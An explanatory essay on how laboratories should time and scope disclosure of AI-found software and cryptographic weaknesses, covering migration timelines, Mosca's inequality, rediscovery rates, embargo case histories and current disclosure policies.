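# Disclosing AI-assisted discoveries that bring a security threat closer

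## What it means to shorten a threat's timeline

AI systems now find weaknesses that human experts had missed, both in software and in the mathematics behind computer security. Some of these findings show that an attack will become feasible sooner than defenders had planned. A laboratory whose model produces such a finding has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. The same information may help both the people who would repair the weakness and the people who would exploit it. On December 2, 2026, for instance, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The announcement did not name the affected systems.

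The threat timeline is the expected time until an attack becomes feasible for a real attacker. A discovery can shorten this estimate overnight, even though the weakness itself is old. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses behind the December announcement "have always existed"; only defenders' knowledge had changed. Governments and companies use that knowledge to schedule expensive work. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to replace their vulnerable cryptography, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. That schedule is too slow if an attack could arrive before those dates.

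### Patching and migrating

A software flaw is a mistake in a particular program. Once somebody reports it, the programmers correct the code and ship an update, which removes the flaw from every machine whose owner installs it. This can take days or weeks. Programmers can't fix a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic system this way, because their code may already do exactly what the specification requires. Organisations instead have to migrate, which means replacing the cryptographic system with another across all the products and data that use it. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts bugs and malware, which organisations can patch or remove once they discover them, with cryptography, a building block that takes many years to replace.

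Replacing an encryption algorithm is slow for several reasons. Two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same algorithm, so operators keep the old one running for partners who have not yet switched. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the history of Triple DES, an encryption method that NIST introduced in 1999 as a stopgap. NIST standardised its successor, AES, in 2001 but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years later. Hardware can take even longer to change because many devices have a fixed key size, and if the required size grows during a device's lifetime, the owner has to buy a new one.

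Migration time also varies widely between users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* (2023) that people with ordinary browsers and operating systems will receive the new cryptography in a software update and may never notice. Owners of bespoke or industrial systems have to choose algorithms and plan the change themselves. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the lifecycles of industrial and embedded systems at 10 to 20 years or more, and argues against a single timeline for every sector.

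An organisation can prepare for a migration before it knows which algorithm will fail. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and protocols while keeping those systems secure and running. For example, if an application calls a cryptographic library through a general interface, engineers can swap the algorithm without rewriting the application. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends building this ability into the current migration, on the grounds that cryptography is now developing faster than organisations are used to.

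### What the attacker could read or forge

Most of the concern is about public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met communicate securely over an open network. Each party has a pair of mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Working out the private key from the public one would require solving a problem for which nobody has published a fast method on ordinary computers, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Browsers, banks and messaging services use these systems for key establishment, in which the parties agree on a shared secret key and then encrypt their traffic with it, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software.

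The security of the arrangement therefore depends on certain problems staying hard. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a sufficiently large quantum computer would solve the problems behind the main public-key systems, although no such machine exists yet. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist attack by both quantum and ordinary computers, and it rests on different problems. NIST finalised the principal post-quantum standards in 2024, but they are not always easy to substitute for the old ones. Barker and colleagues note that a signature under one of the new standards, ML-DSA, takes up 2,420 bytes, while an RSA signature of roughly equal strength takes up 384, and the difference strains networks and small devices.

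An attacker can start before having the means to complete the attack. In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, the mathematician Andrew Regenscheid explains "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary intercepts and stores encrypted traffic today and reads it once the means exist. Medical records or state secrets may still be sensitive by then. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that NSA believes adversaries are already doing this. How widely they do it is less clear. In its 2023 guidance, NCSC noted that storing vast amounts of data for decades is expensive and judged that it would probably be worthwhile only for very high-value information.

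Patching a flaw before anyone exploits it prevents the harm completely. But migrating to new encryption protects only the messages sent afterwards, not the copies an adversary has already collected. Signatures differ because an attacker can't forge one until the attack works, so an organisation is safe if it has switched and stopped accepting the old signatures by then.

### From a theorem to a working attack

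Some announced cryptographic weaknesses are asymptotic results, which describe how the number of steps an attack takes grows as keys get larger. They may reveal little about the keys in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best known attack on a key of n bits takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes n^20. The new attack is better for 4,096-bit keys, at 2^240 steps against 2^1024, but worse for 512-bit keys, at 2^180 against 2^128. If everyone uses 512-bit keys, the new attack has not brought a break any closer. It has shown that the problem has more structure than people thought, which somebody else may exploit better. Anthropic's November 2026 papers on lattice cryptography, a family to which some post-quantum standards belong, had a similar effect. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term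 confidence in structured lattices."

A resource estimate gives the computing power and time that an attack on a particular key size would need. Defenders can compare it with existing and planned machines. If the estimate falls by a factor of a hundred, the threat timeline shortens by the time the hardware industry would have needed to make a hundredfold improvement. Anyone who has a working attack and the equipment to run it can use it immediately.

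The weakness in SHA-1 moved along this path. SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. Its designers expected that search to take about 2^80 steps, but in 2005 researchers found that it would take fewer. Nobody could yet run the attack in practice, but in response NIST urged federal agencies the next year to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Researchers later demonstrated practical attacks, and, as Barker and colleagues recount, NIST now wants SHA-1 gone completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning. In this case an early theoretical result gave defenders useful notice, but many still did not move in time.

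Outsiders cannot place the unpublished December findings on this scale. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the findings weaken mathematical assumptions or break systems completely.

### Mosca's inequality

How soon defenders need to act depends on more than the date of the attack. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to provide long-term confidentiality must migrate even earlier than others. The rule known as Mosca's inequality expresses this with three quantities. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years migration takes, and Z the number of years until an attack works. Data is exposed if

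X + Y > Z.

Mosca had quantum computers in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for an attack that a mathematical discovery makes possible on ordinary machines.

Suppose an organisation must keep its records secret for 10 years, will take 5 years to migrate, and expects the attack in 12 years. The last record it encrypts with the old system, at the end of year 5, must stay secret until year 15, so the attack arrives 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years too early. If a new finding cuts the 12 years to 8, that gap widens to 7 years.

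The gap also measures how much traffic is at risk. In the original case, records from the first two years of the migration are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 12, but those from the remaining three years are exposed. After the finding, everything the organisation encrypts during the migration is exposed, as is everything it sent in the two years before the finding, if somebody collected it. The table shows some variations.

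| Years of secrecy (X) | Years of migration (Y) | Years to the attack (Z) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 5, starting 2 years late | 8 | 9 |

Early notice can mainly change Y, the migration time. The nature of the data determines X, how long it must stay secret, and Z, the time until the attack, depends on what attackers can learn and build. *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) also identifies migration time as the quantity a company may be able to shorten. If the data must stay secret for 10 years and the attack is 12 years away, cutting the migration from 5 years to 2 closes the gap. If the attack is 8 years away, even an instant migration leaves two years of old traffic exposed, although it protects the other five. Every year the organisation waits before starting adds a year to the gap,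 whether it waits out of inertia or because nobody told it about the threat.

The start date can matter more than the speed of the work. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applied a version of the rule to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. The threat there is forged signatures, and the relevant sum is the time to start plus the time to migrate. When migration started promptly in 2026, it finished around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer arriving in 2035. Migration finished too late only in the modelled scenario that combined an early quantum computer with a start delayed until about 2033. The analysis dates from June 2026 and covers only quantum attacks, so its reassuring result depends on its assumption about Z remaining valid.

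Some defenders can move quickly once they have a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST announced in October that it would disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key cryptography after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026), and in early December it promised a faster timetable. But two technology companies with large engineering staffs are a poor guide to what a hospital or a water utility can do. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take down important systems while it is under way.

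The inequality is a rough tool. Nobody knows Z, and *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four families of timing models whose advice diverged, partly because they represented the attack's arrival differently. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) observes that the rule also leaves out what it costs an attacker to collect and store traffic. The rule also treats a system where each broken key opens one conversation the same as one where a single key opens a whole archive. A gap of 7 years therefore shows which data an attacker could read while it still matters, but not how much of it anyone will read.

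### Who can be told, and how much

The finder is the researcher or laboratory that holds the result. Vendors make and maintain the affected products. A standards body such as NIST decides which algorithms others should adopt. A government sets deadlines, runs its own sensitive systems, and may also have intelligence agencies that would like to use the weakness. Users install the updates, and the data at stake is often theirs. Attackers range from criminals to foreign intelligence services. They read whatever the finder publishes, and they may reach the same result without help, which security researchers call rediscovery.

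The finder has four main ways of handling a result.

| Option | Who receives the method | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | People who agree not to make the finding public | Nothing until the embargo ends |
| Staged release | Wider audiences at each step | Growing detail over time |
| Full publication | Everyone at once | The result and its method, to check or use |
| Warning without details | Nobody outside the finder and those it briefs privately | Notice that a weakness exists and advice on what to do |

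A finder can combine an embargo with publication. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, the finder privately tells the people who can fix the flaw first, then normally publishes on an agreed date or deadline.

This sequence suits a flaw that one vendor can repair in private, but a weakness in widely used mathematics has no single vendor. A standards body and a few large companies can begin work under embargo, but the migration eventually involves millions of organisations, too many for a finder to bind to secrecy. The embargo keeps the method from attackers, but it also keeps most defenders from starting, which in Mosca's terms adds to the gap. A warning without details can start the migration while the method stays private, but organisations then have to spend money on a claim they cannot check.

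## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a weakness informs both attackers and defenders, so whether to publish depends on which side can do more with the information. Computer security experts and military planners have traditionally reached opposite conclusions. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system should stay safe even when everyone knows how it works, while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) tried to explain when each slogan is right.

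*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises Swire's reasoning with the examples of open source software and land mines. Software flaws are hard to keep secret because an attacker can try thousands of inputs on their own copy of the program and share whatever works. Programmers who learn of a flaw can also change the code. But an army that published a map of its minefield would learn little from outsiders' comments and would show the enemy where the mines are. A cryptographic weakness fits neither example well, because anyone can study the public algorithms, but defenders can't change them quickly after learning of a flaw.

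This reasoning covers only security. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, adds that a firm may keep a secret to stay ahead of its rivals, or open up its work to attract business. An AI laboratory has both security and competitive motives, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which led it to withhold a result.

### Deadlines and the cost of installing a fix

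Economists have treated the timing of disclosure as a problem of incentives. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) model a social planner who gives the vendor a protected period to fix a flaw before it becomes public. In practice the planner might be CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. The vendor pays to write and test the patch, but its customers suffer most of the damage if attackers strike first, so without outside pressure the vendor has reason to delay. The planner can shorten the protected period to make the vendor act sooner. But if the period is too short, the flaw becomes public before a patch exists, or the vendor rushes out a bad one.

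The best deadline therefore depends on how much faster the vendor could work if it tried. A software company can move engineers from other jobs to fix a flaw sooner. But if a finder gave the world's banks and hospitals 90 days to replace an encryption algorithm, few could do it however hard they tried, and publishing then would help attackers while most systems were still exposed.

Disclosure also imposes costs on users. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update that repairs it. Each user then decides whether the protection is worth the cost of installing the update, and those who don't install it still have a flaw that the hacker now knows about. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws costs the hacker little. AI lowers that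 cost, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But a migration costs far more than a software update, so more users would put it off and remain exposed.

### Where the remedy is slow

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics drew on ideas from software security. One of two students who rebuilt the model, for example, objected that OpenAI had delayed for several months, while software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that such practices depend on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere.

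In their framework, how much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new, if a good fix exists, and if they can get it to everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws, because a patch is quick to write, removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaws themselves, so publication adds less to what they know.

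Disclosure helps defenders less when a flaw is hard to fix, as it is with mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy would have meant replacing locks by hand, in buildings all over the world, with ones that had no master key. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, but locksmiths thought it was irresponsible.

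A cryptographic weakness can be patched like any software flaw in browsers that update automatically, but in industrial equipment it is harder to fix, like a flaw in a physical lock. If the weakness is in one of the new post-quantum systems, there may not yet be an agreed replacement. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for disclosing software flaws therefore applies only to the parts of the migration that work like a software update.

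The two sides also need different information. Programmers usually have to understand a software flaw to repair it, but a hospital replacing an encryption algorithm needs to know only which algorithm to drop and by when. The details of the attack are of no use to it. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, where the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The main exception is the fairly small group of cryptographers who design and assess replacements. They need to know the attack method to check whether a replacement has the same weakness.

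Researchers sometimes defend publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument because every group could make it, and they suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do consider the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves. For software, there is some evidence of how large that chance is.

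### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers for their RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and these exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no released fix. The records covered 2002 to 2016, and over those 14 years outsiders found and made public about 40% of the flaws.

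They also calculated the share of such a collection that an organisation would discard at each clear-out, since it would probably remove flaws that had become public from time to time. The median was 5.76% for yearly clear-outs and 0.87% for clear-outs every 90 days.

The same study also implies a higher yearly risk of discovery than its best-known figure, 5.76%. For 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before public discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months. Under their assumption that the risk of discovery stayed constant over time, the 6.9-year average implies a rate of 1/6.9, or about 0.14 a year. That is roughly a 13% chance of discovery in any one year, more than twice 5.76%. The calculations differ because the 5.76% is a median across yearly intervals, whereas the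 average life is measured from the day the group found each flaw.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from vendors' records and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
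| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers because it included some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically. The authors removed these after other researchers commented on the paper.

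Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found a flaw that one private group already held. That group wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits and may have searched differently from the people who report bugs to vendors. Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties reported the same flaw, and those parties may well have been searching the same code with the same tools.

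Both studies probably undercount duplicate discoveries, because attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret do not appear in either. A critic on the blog hboeck objected that RAND's data could not support a general rate of discovery by outsiders, since nobody knows what other private groups had found. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the patch, after which people have little reason to report the flaw again. In some open source projects this window may be as short as a week. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Other errors inflate the count, as when finders report one bug under several names to collect extra rewards.

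### Whether AI models find the same flaws

Those studies predate AI systems that can search large programs, and in 2026 software maintainers began to see many more duplicate reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. About two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. By spring 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. There were also daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, which had "never happened before".

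Maintainers of other projects noticed this too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) began a discussion on a security mailing list about the flood of AI-assisted reports. Another participant, Clemens Lang, wrote that independent groups were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo. Greg KH (2026), replying for the kernel developers, said that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). The kernel's documentation now has instructions to treat such bugs as already public.

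Maintainers see only the flaws that people report, so their experience does not give a rate. Experiments come closer to giving one. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models four attempts each to find 95 published flaws that their company's AI system had already discovered in eight open source projects. The best model found 65. When the models received a short briefing on the code beforehand, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and together they found 84 of the 95. Because the models missed different flaws, an attacker who ran several of them would do better than one who relied on any single model.

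The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of OpenSSL and much other infrastructure software. The test was easier than a real search in one important respect, because the researchers told each model which files to examine. The flaws were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Other tests suggest that the hardest flaws are much less likely to be rediscovered. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a more capable model from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The security company Semgrep reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that five other models missed two of the flaws Anthropic had described unless they received hints that revealed most of the answer. Both tests date from spring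 2026, and newer models might do better.

Even runs of the same model on the same code often find different flaws. Snyk (2026), another security company, ran Claude on the same code five times. Of the 161 reports that were not on Snyk's list of known flaws, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five, although some of these may have been false alarms. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run found about 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that two runs of the same model found between them. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 45 AI agents, in which agents that coordinated their search found largely different flaws from agents that worked separately. This randomness offers some protection against any one search, but much less against thousands of people searching repeatedly.

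The evidence suggests that rediscovery rates vary widely. If a cheap model can find a flaw, other people may report it within days, but a flaw that the best model can barely find may stay hidden until other models catch up. None of these studies measured how often mathematical results are rediscovered. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that a scientific discovery was normally harder to reproduce than a software flaw, which would mean a lower rate. But Anthropic and OpenAI reported separate findings about deployed cryptography in 2026, so at least two laboratories can do this kind of work.

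### Keeping a secret for 90 days or for five years

A simple formula shows how much the length of time matters. Suppose that other people find a secret weakness at a constant average rate of r times a year. Divide each year into n short intervals, with a chance of r/n that somebody finds it in any one of them. The chance that nobody does so in t years is (1 − r/n)^(nt), which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one rediscovery is therefore

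1 − e^(−rt).

The table is illustrative. The rate of 0.06 corresponds to RAND's yearly figure. The rate of 0.14 corresponds to RAND's average exploit life and is close to the rate that Herr and colleagues' 12.7% would give if it were a yearly chance. The rate of 1 is an invented figure for a weakness that many people with AI tools could find.

| Yearly rate r | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
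|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.5% | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.14 | 3.4% | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 22% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A vendor that needs 90 days to write a patch will probably finish before anyone else finds the flaw, even at the highest rate in the table. An organisation that needs five years to migrate needs the secret to last 20 times as long. So although the weakness is no easier to find, the organisation has a one in four chance of being too late at the lowest rate and is almost certain to be too late at the highest.

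For encrypted data, the method has to stay secret even longer. In the earlier example of Mosca's inequality, some records had to stay secret until year 15. To protect all of them, the method would have to stay unknown until then, and at r = 0.06 there is a 59% chance that somebody finds it by then.

These numbers are a reason not to rely on secrecy alone during a migration, but they do not make immediate publication safer. Publication gives attackers the method on the first day, whereas if the method is withheld, there is a 74% chance at r = 0.06 that nobody else finds it in five years. Defenders can use that time only if somebody tells them they need to migrate.

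The formula's biggest weakness is that it assumes a constant rate of rediscovery. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Flaws vary in how hard they are to find, so one that has gone unnoticed for a year is probably one of the harder ones, and its chance of discovery in the following year is lower than an average would suggest. Better AI models have the opposite effect, because each new release can enable everyone who uses it to find old flaws that were previously too hard to find. If the rate started at 0.06 and doubled every year, the chance of rediscovery over five years would be 84% instead of 26%.

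Leaks add to the risk. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it or having it stolen. Telling 20 people adds only 0.02 to the yearly rate, but telling 1,000 adds about 1, which is enough by itself to produce the bottom row of the table. This is a serious problem for a migration, which needs the cooperation of far more people than a patch does. Even organisations that specialise in secrecy lose control of their secrets. Herr and colleagues cite the NSA, whose stolen tools included one that made the WannaCry worm of 2017 possible.

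Hints can speed up rediscovery too. When well-known researchers publish several flaws in one product, others start looking for more, and Herr and colleagues note that the resulting discoveries are not fully independent. News that a laboratory has broken something may have the same effect, even if the method is not published.

The formula also doesn't distinguish finders who will report the weakness from those who will exploit it. If one finder in ten is hostile, a total rate of 1 rediscovery a year means a hostile rate of 0.1 a year, and the chance that an attacker has the method within five years falls from 99% to 39%. An attacker then has to turn the method into a working attack. This took a median of 22 days for the software flaws in RAND's collection, but an attack based on a mathematical result may require a quantum computer that nobody has built yet.

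## Private notice and deadlines for software flaws

Written rules for coordinated disclosure go back to at least 2000, and there are some measurements of how well they work.

The finder first reports the flaw privately, for example to the vendor's security email address. A good report lists the affected versions, explains what an attacker could do and gives steps to reproduce the flaw. The vendor's engineers follow those steps to confirm that the flaw exists and decide how serious it is. Then they write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and release it as an update, often with a public notice. The notice usually includes a CVE number, an identifier in an international catalogue of known flaws. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time or a few weeks later, so others can check the fix and look for the same mistake in their own products.

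Users may still have to wait for an update after the vendor has fixed a flaw. For example, a company that writes driver software for phone chips sends its fix to the phone makers, who have to build it into their own updates. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero team, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and counts a flaw as fixed only when the phone's owner has installed the update.

If the vendor doesn't answer, denies that the flaw matters or keeps asking for more time, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in, or announce that the details will come out on a fixed date regardless. Without such a threat, as Arora and colleagues argued, the vendor has reason to delay.

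### Deadlines at CERT/CC and Project Zero

On October 9, 2000, CERT/CC (2000) began publishing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Some critics thought this was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he doubted that any policy could satisfy both sides.

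CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days. It allows an earlier or later date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if fixing the flaw requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC also negotiates with vendors who have concerns about the date.

Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own, and gives vendors 90 days to patch them. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch (Willis, 2021). If a vendor met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch released on day 85 led to publication on day 115. A vendor that missed the deadline normally lost the extra 30 days, and the details came out while its users were still exposed.

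Most vendors meet the deadline. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the team's first 154 repaired bugs within 90 days. The share rose to 95% for bugs both filed and fixed after October 1, 2014, but that figure is inflated because it excludes bugs from that period that were still unfixed, which were probably the slow ones.

Schoen (2022) gave fuller data on 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them, and their average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days to 52. The table gives the average number of days, with the number of flaws in brackets.

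| Vendor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 63 (13) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 87 (18) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 22 (13) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 22 (8) | 15 (5) |
| Others | 63 (54) | 54 (35) | 29 (14) |
| All | 67 (199) | 54 (87) | 52 (63) |

Much of the improvement came from the "others", a mixed group that changed from year to year. The average for the four named vendors together fell from about 68 days to 59, and Google was slightly slower in 2021 than in 2019. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's choice of targets affects the results.

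It is also hard to tell how much the deadline contributed, because Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors working without one. Schoen suspects vendors handle the team's reports faster than other people's because they know publication will follow. Project Zero (2019) gives two examples that also suggest the deadline helped. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years of bugs in the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

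In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Phone makers and others who depend on the vendor then know that a fix should be coming. Willis expected the trial to draw attention to unfixed bugs but denied that it would help attackers, because the team withholds technical details that would materially help someone find the flaw. That was a reasonable judgment in 2025, but a product's name is a more useful hint now that anyone can have an AI model search its code, at least if the product is small enough to search thoroughly.

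### Meltdown and Spectre

Project Zero has extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest well-known extension was for Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in processors from Intel and other manufacturers. They let a program read data, such as passwords, that the processor should have kept from it. Jann Horn, a Project Zero researcher, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Under the usual rule, Google would have published on August 30. But the repair involved operating systems, browsers, cloud services and the processors' internal code, so the companies agreed to wait until January 9, 2018.

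Intel told some of its largest customers and partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. It did not tell the US government, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. CERT/CC found out when the public did. In its first notice, it advised owners to replace their processors, but it soon withdrew that advice. Many smaller cloud companies also had no warning, and some of them pooled what they learned in a chat channel. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December.

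The companies disclosed the flaw on January 3, six days earlier than planned and 216 days after Horn's report. Linux's developers work in public, and outsiders had noticed them rushing through a large change to how the kernel protects its memory. An AMD engineer then revealed more by posting a message explaining why AMD's processors didn't need the change. The Register, a technology news site, described the flaw on January 2.

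Some of the fixes were faulty even after seven months of preparation. Microsoft paused its update for some computers with AMD processors because it stopped them from starting. On January 22 Intel asked customers to stop installing its new processor code, which was making machines restart unexpectedly. Testing on more kinds of machine might have caught these faults, but that would have meant telling more people about the flaws, and information was already leaking despite the embargo.

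The embargo gave the largest companies time to protect many users before the details were public. It is unclear whether attackers knew earlier. At least three teams discovered Meltdown independently, so the companies could not assume that they alone knew about it.

### ROCA

The ROCA flaw of 2017 was closer to a cryptographic weakness. Chips from the German company Infineon generated faulty RSA keys, so anyone with the public key could work out the private one. Researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and elsewhere discovered the flaw and estimated that breaking a key of a common size would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. The chips were in laptops, security tokens and identity cards, including those that people in Estonia used to sign contracts and vote online.

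| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The researchers told Infineon and agreed to wait eight months |
| August 30 | They told the Estonian government |
| September 5 | Estonia warned the public that a flaw affected about 750,000 cards, without explaining the method |
| October 16 | The researchers announced the flaw and released a tool for testing keys |
| Early November | They presented the full paper, and Estonia suspended the certificates of cards that still had faulty keys |

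Estonia learned of the flaw six months after Infineon did and had 47 days before the announcement. Its officials later accused Gemalto, which made the cards, of failing to warn them, but Gemalto disputed this. In that time, the government closed its public database of keys to make an attack harder and went ahead with local elections that included online voting. When it asked people to update their cards, so many tried at once that the system struggled, and the government gave priority to doctors and officials.

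Estonia could repair the cards that quickly because their chips already supported a second type of key. It could switch the cards to that key over the internet instead of printing 750,000 new cards. Owners of some other devices had to replace the hardware.

The October announcement withheld the method, but within weeks the cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed an attack from the limited information available, before the paper came out. Eight months had been enough time for Infineon and the large computer companies to prepare, but a government that depended on the chips did not know about the problem for most of that time.

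### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

AI laboratories now report large numbers of flaws in other people's software. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that from January it would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day deadline was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug. The company believes that neither assumption still holds, and reports that as models improve, it sees more cases of the same bug being found independently.

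Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress can ask for a 14-day extension. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. Anthropic normally has a person confirm each finding before sending it, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

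OpenAI sets no fixed deadline. It adopted its first policy for reporting flaws to others in June 2025. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explained that more capable AI systems would make the practice necessary. The September version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), keeps reports private by default and usually requires the vendor's consent to publish. OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or hasn't acted diligently, or if it judges disclosure essential to protect users or the public. This gives a struggling maintainer more time, but it puts less pressure on a vendor that wants to delay than a known date would.

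| Organisation | Normal time from report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw | Wait for full details after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | No general rule |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | Follows a separate Google policy | None beyond the deadline |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days, by severity | 7 days | 30 days |
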